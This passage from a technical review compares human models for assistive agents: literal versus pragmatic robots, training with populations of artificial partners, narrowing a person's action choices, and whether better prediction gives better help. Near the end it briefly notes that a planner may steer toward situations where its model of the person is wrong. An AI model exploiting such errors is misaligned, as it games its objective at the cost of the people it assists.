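R1's probability for the person's true goal rises only from 0.2 to 1/3. Goal 2 is still twice as likely under R1's model, so R1 puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this by starting with the top block instead, because R1 would treat that as proof of goal 2, add a block at the side and finish the same wrong shape.

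This happens whenever the prior is below 1/3. Lazarski and Fisac call the limit on R1's belief an inference ceiling. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't raise the ceiling, because a perfectly rational person with goal 2 who ignores the robot would still put the block at the side half the time.

Under H2, a person with goal 2 has a reason to start by putting a block on top. Suppose R1's own rationality parameter is 1 and its prior for goal 1 is 0.2. If the person puts a block on top, R1 assigns goal 2 probability 1 and completes it with probability 0.88, for an expected reward of about 1.76. If the person puts the block at the side, R1 assigns goal 2 a lower probability and completes it with probability 0.66, for an expected reward of about 1.32. Under goal 1 the side is better, with an expected reward of 0.68 against −0.24 for the top.

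Each goal now has its own move, so R3 takes a block at the side as a sign of goal 1. As H2's rationality parameter increases, R3's belief in goal 1 approaches 1. With a parameter of 10, this belief rises from the prior of 0.2 to 0.95, and R3 builds the right shape. With a parameter of 1, it rises only to 0.31, and R3 makes the same mistake as R1.

The signal also depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1's parameter is 5 instead of 1, it almost always completes goal 2 whatever the person does, and the two moves differ in value to H2 by only about 0.07. Even an H2 with a parameter of 10 then leaves R3's belief at about 1/3. Lazarski and Fisac show that for priors below 1/3, H2's precision has to grow exponentially with R1's to keep the signal clear. Real people are unlikely to notice such small differences. They might still settle on the same convention, because a block at the side is the obvious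 way to ask for more blocks there.

### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fisac prove that R3 and H2, in the limit of perfect rationality, play the best possible strategy for the whole game if two conditions hold. First, each goal must have its own signal, so none of H2's best actions under one goal can also be a best action under another. Second, signalling must not reduce the reward the pair can earn below what they could earn if the robot had known the goal from the start.

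In the proof, the person's action reveals the goal to R3. Because signalling loses no reward, the pair earns the full reward available to a fully informed team, which is the most any strategy can earn. A simple algorithm checks the two conditions and finds the signals in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The requirement for separate signals rules out the many tasks that have fewer actions than goals. The Minecraft task has far more possible houses than actions, so no single action could identify the house. Lazarski and Fisac leave to later work the case where one action narrows down the goals without identifying one. The other condition fails when the clearest action is a detour. The loops on Ho and colleagues' coloured grid carried no penalty, but they would have if every step had lost a point.

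Lazarski and Fisac tested the theory computationally, without human participants. They calculated the beliefs of R1 and R3 in the block example for a range of priors and rationality parameters. The simulated person always behaved as R3's model predicted.

### The cost of expecting a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is literal or pedagogic. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and must learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its belief to 1/3, while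 a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to zero. If grass is allowed and the person was literal, the pragmatic robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking. Let $H_L$ and $H_P$ be the literal and pedagogic person, $R_L$ and $R_P$ the literal and pragmatic robot, and $U$ their shared payoff. Then

$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P).$$

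The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic person. The second holds because a person does at least as well by teaching a literal robot as by ignoring it. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The result covers every game with a shared payoff. It requires only that the person do no worse by teaching than by acting literally, so the teaching need not be optimal.

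The block example illustrates the ranking. Suppose 20% of people have goal 1, the robot's prior is correct, and everyone chooses their best action, with literal people splitting ties evenly. The average rewards are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The literal robot always builds the shape for goal 2, which satisfies 80% of people. The pragmatic robot satisfies every pedagogic person. But literal people with goal 2 put their block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then wrongly builds the shape for goal 1.

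On these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people are pedagogic. If 5% of people have goal 1, that threshold rises to nearly 90%, because the robot helps a small minority and puts a large majority at risk. Milli and Dragan's ranking shows which mismatch has the lower payoff, but a designer also needs to know how common each kind of person is.

### Why the literal robot did well with real teachers

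Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' coloured grid. The literal model of a person was the Boltzmann formula. The pedagogic model used the same formula with an additional reward for teaching,

$$r' = r + \kappa\left[b_{t+1}(\theta) - b_t(\theta)\right],$$

where $b_t(\theta)$ is a literal robot's belief in the true rules at step $t$, and $\kappa$ is how much the person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan used the parameter values that Ho and colleagues had found to match people's demonstrations best. Each robot watched a person's route and guessed which of the eight sets of rules was true.

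As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate when watching literal people than the literal robot was when watching people who were trying to teach. But when both robots watched people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the pragmatic robot had no advantage in the situation it was designed for. It did beat the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

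The obvious explanation is that real teachers don't always follow the pedagogic model. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

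They also tried a model in which each person chooses each action from the pedagogic policy with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise from the literal one. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 fitted the teachers best as a group, but individuals differed widely. The pragmatic robot was 97% accurate when everyone was simulated at 0.5, but its accuracy fell to 90% again when each person was simulated at their own value.

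This accounts for only part of the result, because even at 90% the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model didn't help either, although that model predicted people's actions much better.

The grass example suggests why a literal robot may be safer even when people do teach. A pragmatic robot infers a lot from what the person didn't do, and those inferences are sound only if the person would have done it under the other goal. A teacher who thinks the point is already clear, or who would make it differently, will mislead the robot. The literal robot draws weaker conclusions from missing signals but still benefits when a teacher chooses a clearer route. Milli and Dragan therefore suggest working on robots that are easier to teach.

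Their evidence comes from one small grid, and the robots only had to infer the rules from finished routes. The people never saw what a robot had inferred, so they could not correct it.

### Allowing for both kinds of person

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, studied people who could see how the system responded. A search system tries to find a target word by suggesting other words and asking whether each is relevant. A naive user judges each word on its merits. A strategic user may answer yes to a fairly poor suggestion because it will move the search in the right direction. The researchers gave the system a mixed model of the user's answer $y$,

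$$p(y) = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{naive}}(y) + \alpha\, p_{\text{strategic}}(y),$$

and let it learn $\alpha$ during the search.

In simulation, a system that assumed strategic answers did much worse when the user was naive. With either kind of user, the system with the mixed model did about as well as one that was given the user's type. Ten students and researchers also searched for 20 words each. They got better suggestions from the system with the mixed model than from one that assumed they were naive, and the difference was significant after 12 questions.

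This is the best evidence here that live users benefit when a system allows for teaching. It comes from ten people giving yes-or-no answers, and Peltola and colleagues didn't have them try a system that always expected strategic answers. The study therefore supports allowing for teaching, but not assuming it. It is also unclear why a mixed model helped in this task and not in Milli and Dragan's. It may have helped here because users saw the next suggestion after every answer and could adjust their teaching as they went.

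Ignoring teaching also has drawbacks. In simulations with a small artificial vocabulary, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) found in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* that a system learning a language from pragmatic speakers needs to reason about the speaker and the context. Every learner, including the pragmatic ones, did better with explicit, literal language.

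An assistant that allows for both kinds of person still has to act on what it learns about them. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), language models built structures from two speakers' instructions. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number. Pia did so only when the builder could infer the missing detail from the previous structure, but with Lisa the same inference was wrong in 8 of 12 cases. The builder gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. A builder who had worked out how the speakers differed would never question Pia and would always question Lisa, because inferring the detail with Lisa loses about 3 points on average, while asking her gains 5.

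None of the three models, all from 2025, came close to this. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 questions on average and Lisa 9.5. GPT-5.1 asked almost none and got only 73.1% of the structures right. Yet in a separate test, all three had reported less confidence in Lisa's incomplete instructions than in Pia's, although for Claude the difference was tiny. In a similar task, people who asked at least one question asked questions in 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered them.

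### The reply from control

Lazarski and Fisac respond to Milli and Dragan by changing what counts as success. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is accurate, and that this gives the person more control over the outcome. They also expect a pragmatic robot to be less overconfident than a literal one.

The block example supports the point about control. When the prior for goal 1 is 0.2, the literal robot builds the shape for goal 2 whatever the person does. The pragmatic robot builds one shape if the person starts at the side and the other if they start on top. With the pragmatic robot, someone who gets the wrong shape could learn to make the other move next time. This is plausible, since the Overcooked players in Carroll and colleagues' study worked out their artificial partners' habits within a game. Being able to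 correct the robot this way matters most to people with unusual goals, whom the literal robot fails every time.

But control helps a person only if they know how the robot will interpret their actions. A newcomer with goal 2 who happens to start at the side gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot and the right one from the literal robot. Fisac and colleagues describe a related difficulty. A robot could learn that a blue button means "fetch the blue object" and a red one "fetch the red object", or the reverse. Either convention works if the person and the robot share it, but if they don't, a more responsive robot will reliably fetch the wrong object.

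Lazarski and Fisac report no experiment in which the robot's model of the person is wrong, and they don't measure how much control people gain. Milli and Dragan's recordings can't be used to test the reply either, because nobody in them was reacting to a robot. A proper test would have people work repeatedly with both kinds of robot, without being told which was which, and would count early mistakes and measure how quickly people learned to steer the robot.

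## The case for relying on little or no explicit human model

Every human model described so far is wrong about some people in some situations. A designer can keep improving the model, or can design help that depends on it less, such as digging out a foundation in Minecraft. Learning entirely by trial and error, as the model-free robot driver did in Swamy and colleagues' tests, takes far too much data for an assistant that has to practise on real people. So researchers have instead trained assistants with a wide variety of artificial partners, or had them narrow down the options and leave the choice to the person.

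### Practising with many artificial partners

Suppose an agent and a person meet ten times in a narrow corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. An agent trained by self-play settles on one side, say the left. It always passes people who keep left, but it passes people who keep right only if they switch sides. An agent that has practised with both kinds of partner can guess a side at the first meeting and copy the person afterwards, so it averages 9.5 successful passes out of ten with either kind.

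Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Fictitious Co-Play, which needs no recordings of people:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each starting from different random network weights. Because they never meet, they can settle on different habits.
2. Save three copies of each agent: one before any training, one when it earns half of its final reward, and one at the end. This gives 96 partners with different levels of skill, at no extra training cost.
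3. Freeze all 96 partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, with a partner drawn at random for each game.

If $\pi_i$ is the policy of partner $i$, the new agent's policy $\pi_R$ should make the average return as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96} J(\pi_i, \pi_R).$$

The new agent's network has a memory, so it can adjust to a partner during the game. The partners are frozen, so the agent has to adapt to them. When a whole population learns together instead, its members tend towards the same way of playing.

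Strouse and colleagues tested the method in a version of Overcooked. The agent and a model trained to imitate human players together delivered 10.6 soups per game. When the researchers left untrained and half-trained partners out of the agent's training, the number fell to 4.7. The same change reduced deliveries with an untrained partner from 8.6 to 1.0. Also varying the training partners' network designs brought no further improvement. The unskilled partners may have helped because people playing Overcooked stand still much of the time, which a fully trained self-play partner rarely does.

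In the main study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. They delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, trained in a population that learned together, or trained with a model that imitated human play. They also preferred it to the others. It used the two cooking pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

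This result was surprising in 2021 because training with a cloned human had been the best method in this game. But the clone was a fairly weak baseline. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the clone on half of that data, while Carroll and colleagues had recorded about 16. Fictitious Co-Play also assumes a known and fixed reward, so the agent has to adapt to how its partner works but never has to find out what the partner wants. In an assistance game, the designer would have to vary the partners' goals too.

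### The population is an assumption about people

The pool of partners replaces the human model. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent for a person who is equally likely to be any of the 96 partners. A third of the partners have had no training, which is like assuming that one person in three acts more or less at random. People don't really behave this way, but the assumption was close enough to be useful in Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that researchers choose the partners by hand and can build in their own biases, and that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool.

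Researchers have since tried to make the pool more varied. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), they have rewarded populations for being less predictable on average, given each partner random extra rewards to imitate personal biases, and trained networks that can generate an unlimited number of partners.

More variety doesn't reliably produce a better assistant. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured how differently the $N$ members of a population would act in the same situation $s$:

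$$D(s) = H\left(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H\left(\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\right).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an action is, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the members' policies. If one agent always goes left and another always goes up, $D$ is 0.69 with natural logarithms. If both choose left or up with equal probability, $D$ is 0 because their policies are identical.

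Averaged over five kitchens, the variety score was highest, at 0.43, for the population from a method called CoMeDi. A Fictitious Co-Play population scored 0.31, and Zhang and colleagues' own population was the least varied, at 0.30. But when 73 people played with assistants from all the methods in two kitchens, they got their highest game scores with the assistant trained on Zhang and colleagues' population.

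The likely reason is that the assistant and its partners had practised in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens. The two kitchens in the study were new to this assistant, whereas most of its rivals had trained in them. In 100 other unfamiliar kitchens, the assistants that had trained in a single kitchen failed almost completely. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety among partners, because the training differed in several ways. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested that effect more directly in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity*. They built the most behaviourally varied Overcooked population they could, and the assistant trained with it coordinated worse with new partners.

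Training partners can vary in ways that people don't, and they can also lack variation that people have. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found an example of this missing variation in a simulated game about carrying furniture, in which players can move in any direction and objects have weight and friction. On one map, an assistant trained with CoMeDi completed 63% of the task with familiar stand-ins for people, but 38% with unfamiliar ones. An assistant trained on recordings of people fell less, from 79% to 71%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the CoMeDi partners still differed in whether they went left or right, but that their detailed movements had become much the same. On a harder map, both assistants lost more than a third of their score.

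*PopGen* (2026) tries to generate partners with meaningfully different strategies by writing each partner's behaviour as a program. Assistants trained with these partners outperformed assistants trained with earlier population methods in four environments, most clearly in their worst cases. All the test partners were artificial, so the study can't show whether the programs differ in the ways people do.

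### Offering a set of actions

An assistant can also avoid predicting a person's choice by letting them make it. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent trained for the task scores every available action, and the person must choose from those that score nearly as well as the best. The system treats the human policy as unknown and allows for the person having information the agent lacks, such as what a doctor learns by talking to a patient.

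The scores $\tilde{q}(s,a)$ run from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best, $a^*$. The system offers $a^*$ and every other action that satisfies

$$\tilde{q}(s,a) + W \ge \tilde{q}(s,a^*) - \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is a small random boost and $\varepsilon$ sets how much choice the person has. Suppose five actions score 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.4 and 0, and the boost is negligible. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the person chooses between two actions, and with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ among three. With $\varepsilon = 1$ they may take any action, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ the agent in effect decides for them.

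The best $\varepsilon$ depends on how well people choose, which the system doesn't know, so Straitouri and colleagues find it by experiment. In each trial, someone plays a complete game with a given $\varepsilon$. The search begins by splitting the range from 0 to 1 in half and trying the midpoint of each half several times. It drops any interval whose average reward is far below the best, cuts the remaining intervals in half and tries their midpoints more often. It repeats this until it has used all its allotted games.

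Dropping an interval after testing one point in it is safe only if nearby values of $\varepsilon$ give similar results. The random boost ensures this. Without it, a tiny increase in $\varepsilon$ could suddenly add an action to the set. With it, the chance of offering each set changes gradually. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the average reward then changes by at most $L_v$ times the change in $\varepsilon$, where

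$$L_v = \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}} \cdot \frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the boost and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. This limit holds however people choose, but it is very loose. With the study's values ($\sigma = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$), $L_v$ is more than 1.5 million, while the study used a limit of 150 when running the search. The evidence that the search works in practice is therefore experimental.

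In a test of the system, 1,600 people played 16,000 games about a forest fire on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the system greyed out the burning tiles that were not in the set. The reward was the negative of the number of tiles that caught fire. At the best setting, with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, people's reward was 29.65% better than when they could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than when the AI agent played alone.

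Most of the improvement over people playing alone therefore came from the agent, which was already much better at the game than they were. The extra 2.31% is statistically significant and shows that people added something, but it may be slightly too high because the researchers picked the best of about 45 settings using the same games they used to measure the gain. Tuning may also take many trials in other tasks. In the run shown in detail, the search was allowed 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people played, so it had to reuse recorded results.

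Unlike the advice that Dieckow and Murena studied, these sets don't depend on people's willingness to follow suggestions, because the other actions are unavailable. But a person also can't overrule the agent when it leaves out the right action. And the system can avoid modelling how people choose only because it is already given their goal. If the player instead cared most about saving one corner of the forest, the agent would score the tiles wrongly and might grey out the ones that mattered. To infer that preference from the player's choices, it would need a model of how the player chooses.

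The agent's scores, like the chess engine's evaluations in Narayanan and colleagues' study, are based on stronger play afterwards than a person may manage. Tuning $\varepsilon$ can partly correct for this on average, but the same value applies in every situation.

### Does predicting the partner help?

An assistant can form something like a human model even if nobody gives it one. Zhang and colleagues gave their assistant an extra training task, predicting the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. Assistants trained without this task scored lower with unfamiliar partners. The researchers could estimate a partner's skill from the network's internal activity, and for human players the estimate loosely matched their self-reported experience with Overcooked. The assistant also adapted to the partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot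 if the partner was skilled, but with a beginner it tended to finish filling the other pot to make sure at least one soup got made.

Three other studies tested assistants that explicitly predict what their partner will do and then choose an action. Their results seem to conflict.

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict*, gave 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes to pairs of language-model agents, one controlling a robot and the other a simulated human. They tested four language models, each with four levels of information about the partner and the objects in the house. Telling the agents to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points in 15 of the 16 combinations. Each combination ran only once, so the individual differences are uncertain, but a pattern this consistent would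 be very unlikely by chance.

Kang and colleagues' furniture-carrying assistant did benefit from prediction. It considers four possible actions, guesses what the partner will do at the same moment, simulates the result of each pair of actions and takes the action that leaves the objects closest to their destination. Replacing the guesses with random actions lowered the completion rate from 50% to 40% on familiar maps and from 43% to 37% with unfamiliar objects.

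The third study, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a different team. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write an Overcooked assistant as two sets of if-then rules. One set predicts the partner's next step, and the other uses that prediction in choosing the assistant's action. Twenty people tried three versions. In all five kitchens, their average score was highest with the full version, lower when GPT-4o wrote both sets but the action rules didn't use the prediction, and lowest when there was no prediction. Most differences were statistically significant, but the sample was small.

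Differences in prediction accuracy account for part of the disagreement. The household agents predicted poorly. At best, they correctly named the type of action their partner would take next, such as picking something up, about 35% of the time. Two models were also tested with complete knowledge of the house, and they were still right less than half the time. Kang and colleagues' assistant only had to predict the partner's immediate movement, and it came within 10% of the true value in 71% of cases. Prediction was easy in Overcooked too, because a player's next step often follows from what they are holding, and someone with an onion will usually put it in a pot.

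For DeepSeek V3.2, one of the household models, more accurate prediction clearly went with less harm. As the agents received more information, the robot's accuracy on a more lenient measure rose from 28% to 49%, and the loss from predicting shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. The two Llama models did not show this pattern, so accuracy can't fully explain the loss.

Prediction also had mixed effects on the number of simulation steps. With the least information, DeepSeek's agents needed 5,486 steps per task when they had to predict and 3,857 when they didn't. But prediction saved steps for the larger Llama model when the agents could see what their partner was doing. In the furniture game, trying all 16 combinations of the agent's four actions and its partner's four raised the completion rate by only about one percentage point but increased the time per decision from 69 to 210 milliseconds, which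 is too slow for a game that runs at ten steps a second. The Overcooked rules avoid most of this delay because GPT-4o does its work in advance and the finished rules run as ordinary code. They responded 97% faster than the average of two assistants that call a language model during play.

The assistants also *used* their predictions differently. Suppose an assistant thinks that its partner will wash a plate with probability $q$. If it leaves the plate and the partner doesn't wash it, the loss is $L$. If it goes to wash the plate and the partner does too, the wasted effort costs $c$. Leaving the plate is better only if $(1-q)L < qc$, or

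$$q > \frac{L}{L+c}.$$

If an unwashed plate is four times as bad as the wasted effort, the assistant should leave it only when $q$ is above 0.8. An assistant that plans around its best guess ignores this threshold. Szlatincsán and colleagues think their agents did something similar, treating a job as taken care of because they expected the partner to do it. In 10 of the 16 combinations, prediction reduced unnecessary work but success also fell, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers did not test it directly, and the instruction to predict also made the prompts longer and added a list of the partner's possible actions.

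The same agents wasted less effort when they could see what their partner was already doing in a shared room. This held for all four models, and DeepSeek's share of unnecessary actions fell from 38% to 28%. A language model also controlled the simulated human, so the study doesn't show how a real person would respond to a robot that held back.

In the furniture game, a wrong guess did much less harm. With random guesses, the assistant chose the best of its four candidate actions about 25% of the time, no better than chance, and its completion rate was about the same as that of a version with no simulation. Bad predictions cancelled the benefit of planning but did no further harm. This is probably because all four actions came from a policy trained on recordings of people, so even a random pick was fairly sensible, and because the assistant could reconsider within a fraction of a second.

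The Overcooked rules were more vulnerable to bad predictions. When Zhang and colleagues paired them with other AI agents instead of people, the version that ignored its predictions during play did best in six of ten tests, and the version with no prediction did worst in all ten. Writing rules for the partner's behaviour seems to have led GPT-4o to write better rules for the assistant's own actions, whoever the partner was. Acting on the predictions during play helped more consistently with people, perhaps because the AI partners' behaviour was harder to interpret.

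## Does better prediction make a better assistant?

The human model with the lowest cross-entropy doesn't always produce the best assistant, because cross-entropy counts every step equally and good help may depend on only a few of them. Comparing models by cross-entropy does save a lot of work, since a designer can measure it from recordings alone, while measuring the help a model leads to takes a trained assistant and a user study.

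### Nine routine steps and a fork

Suppose a person and an assistant are carrying a sofa through a large building. On nine steps in ten the person just walks on, and the assistant's best action is the same whatever it predicts. On the tenth they reach a fork. The person goes left 90% of the time and right otherwise, and the assistant has to pick the same side at the same moment. A designer has two models of this person:

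| | Probability of the routine action | Probability of left at a fork | Cross-entropy | Forks where the assistant matches the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Model Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 90% |

For P, the cross-entropy in natural logarithms (nats) is

$$0.9\,(-\ln 0.9) + 0.1\left[0.9\,(-\ln 0.4) + 0.1\,(-\ln 0.6)\right] \approx 0.18.$$

P predicts much better than Q overall because it does well on the routine steps. But at a fork, P gives going right the higher probability, so an assistant that plans with P goes right, which matches the person's choice only 10% of the time. Q's predictions are vague on the routine steps, but that doesn't make its assistant's help any worse, and its assistant matches the person at 90% of forks.

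Scoring the models only at forks ranks them correctly, with 0.88 for P and 0.33 for Q, but the score still doesn't measure how much the assistant helps. A third model that gave left a probability of 0.51 would score 0.68 at the forks, about twice as bad as Q. Yet its assistant would match the person as often as Q's, because the assistant only uses which side is likelier. The exact probability matters if the assistant has another option, such as stopping to ask. Suppose the penalty for asking is a fifth of the penalty for a mismatch. With Q, the estimated chance of a mismatch is 10%, so the assistant goes ahead. With the third model, the estimate is 49%, so the assistant asks at every fork and incurs twice the average penalty of going ahead.

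Researchers who train AI systems inside learned simulators have the same problem. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found that a simulator's one-step accuracy does not always correlate with how well the resulting system performs its task. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), describes this as a common finding. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the room badly but is perfect for choosing actions, because the static affects nothing.

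Higher accuracy can also accompany better help, as it did when Suh and colleagues cloned their simulated user from real messages. It is therefore useful to know how accurate a model must be to guarantee good help.

### How much accuracy is enough

The guarantee uses total variation, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, or equivalently the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of actions. If P assigns a probability of 0.4 to going left at a fork and the true probability is 0.9, the total variation is 0.5.

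Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and $R$, and the model's action probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the person's in total variation for every goal and after every possible history. Then an assistant that plays an exact best response to the model earns at most $2T^2\epsilon R$ less than the best possible assistant for the real person.

To see why, fix any assistant policy $\pi_R$ and imagine running it twice, once with the real person and once with the model. As long as the two runs have the same history, their action probabilities overlap by at least $1-\epsilon$, so the random draws can be paired in such a way that the two actions agree with at least that probability. The chance that the runs have separated by step $t$ is therefore at most $t\epsilon$. Until they separate they earn the same reward, and after that they differ by at most $R$ per step. If $J$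 is the expected return with the real person and $\hat{J}$ the expected return with the model, then

$$\left|J(\pi_R) - \hat{J}(\pi_R)\right| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\epsilon R = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\epsilon R \le T^2 \epsilon R.$$

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best response to the person and $\hat{\pi}$ the best response to the model. The loss from planning with the model splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \left[J(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\hat{J}(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\hat{\pi})\right] + \left[\hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})\right].$$

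The first and last parts are each at most $T^2\epsilon R$, by the previous step. The middle part can't be positive, because $\hat{\pi}$ is the best policy for the model. The three parts therefore add up to at most $2T^2\epsilon R$.

One factor of $T$ comes from the growing chance that something has gone wrong, and the other from the number of steps it can affect, much as with a clone's compounding errors. If the task never ends but later reward counts for less, the sum in the first step becomes $\epsilon R/(1-\gamma)^2$, the form Dann and colleagues use. Such a result is called a "simulation lemma". *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a sharper version that is tight even in its constants and grows less than proportionally with the model's error.

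The guarantee requires a very accurate model. No assistant can lose more than $TR$, so the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2T)$. An episode in the Minecraft task can last 1,500 steps, which would require the model to be within about 0.0003 of the person in every situation. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistants with a discount factor of 0.95, so reward 20 steps away counts for only about a third as much as immediate reward. Taking $T$ as 20 relaxes the requirement to 0.025, which is still far more precision than 18 recordings could establish.

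An assistant can still help well when the guarantee fails. Q is off by 0.5 on the routine steps and P is off by 0.5 at the forks. The bound is equally poor for both because it doesn't account for which errors matter.

### Why a good average on old data is not enough

Cross-entropy on recordings doesn't establish that $\epsilon$ is small. Cross-entropy is the sum of the person's unpredictability and the model's error (measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, another distance between distributions). A score of 1.9 could come from a perfect model of an unpredictable person or a poor model of a predictable one. The score is also an average, while the guarantee requires the error to be small after every history, including histories that no recording contains.

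The new assistant changes the histories. Dann and colleagues handle this with a coverage constant $\kappa$, the largest factor by which a new policy could make any situation more frequent than it was in the data. Suppose a model is completely wrong in a situation that makes up one in 1,000 recorded steps, and perfect everywhere else. Its average total variation is 0.001. If the new assistant brings about that situation on every second step, $\kappa$ is at least 500 and the average error rises to 0.5. If the recordings never contain the situation, $\kappa$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version of the lemma, which averages the model's error over the data and needs a second term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

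A planner may even steer toward situations where its model of the person is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a person will finish any wall the assistant starts, the planner will overrate starting walls. *Mismatched No More* (2021) notes that a system in training may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

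In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in simulated driving. They took eight methods for predicting where other road users will go, ranging from assuming that everyone keeps their present speed to large neural networks, and fitted them to recordings from a traffic simulator. They then paired each method with each of two planners to drive an automated car through 50 scenarios in the same simulator. Their measure of driving performance combined safety, speed and smoothness.

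Average error on the recordings had no significant correlation with driving performance for either planner. With the more sophisticated planner, less accurate predictors tended to lead to better driving. When Tran and colleagues instead measured each predictor's error while it was controlling the car, accuracy correlated strongly with performance. They attribute 77% of the original discrepancy with one planner, and 70% with the other, to other road users reacting to the car, which means that each predictor affects the traffic it has to predict. The study used only eight predictors and no human drivers, but the result suggests that scoring a human model on interactions with the assistant it produced would be an easy improvement in practice.

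Better predictors sometimes lead to better plans in recorded traffic too. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared a learned predictor with one that only extrapolates each vehicle's movement. The learned predictor was more accurate and gave better plans, and it did better still when it took the automated car's own plan into account. A crude model leaves a lot of room for improvement, so accuracy and quality of help are more likely to conflict when a designer is choosing among models that are all fairly good.

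### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for their building assistant on prediction, building pace and the assistants they produced. Two were reward-based. One learned to build through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. The other learned through AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search. Three were clones, one trained on the nine sessions in which people built alone, one on the nine in which they had an assistant, and one on all 18. The last three used piKL to add search to each clone.

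Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed piKL to fix a weakness of imitation in games such as chess, where clones of strong players play worse than the players do. The idea is to search for good actions while paying a penalty for departing from the clone. In its simplest form, the probability of an action is

$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s, \theta)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a;\theta)}{\lambda}\right),$$

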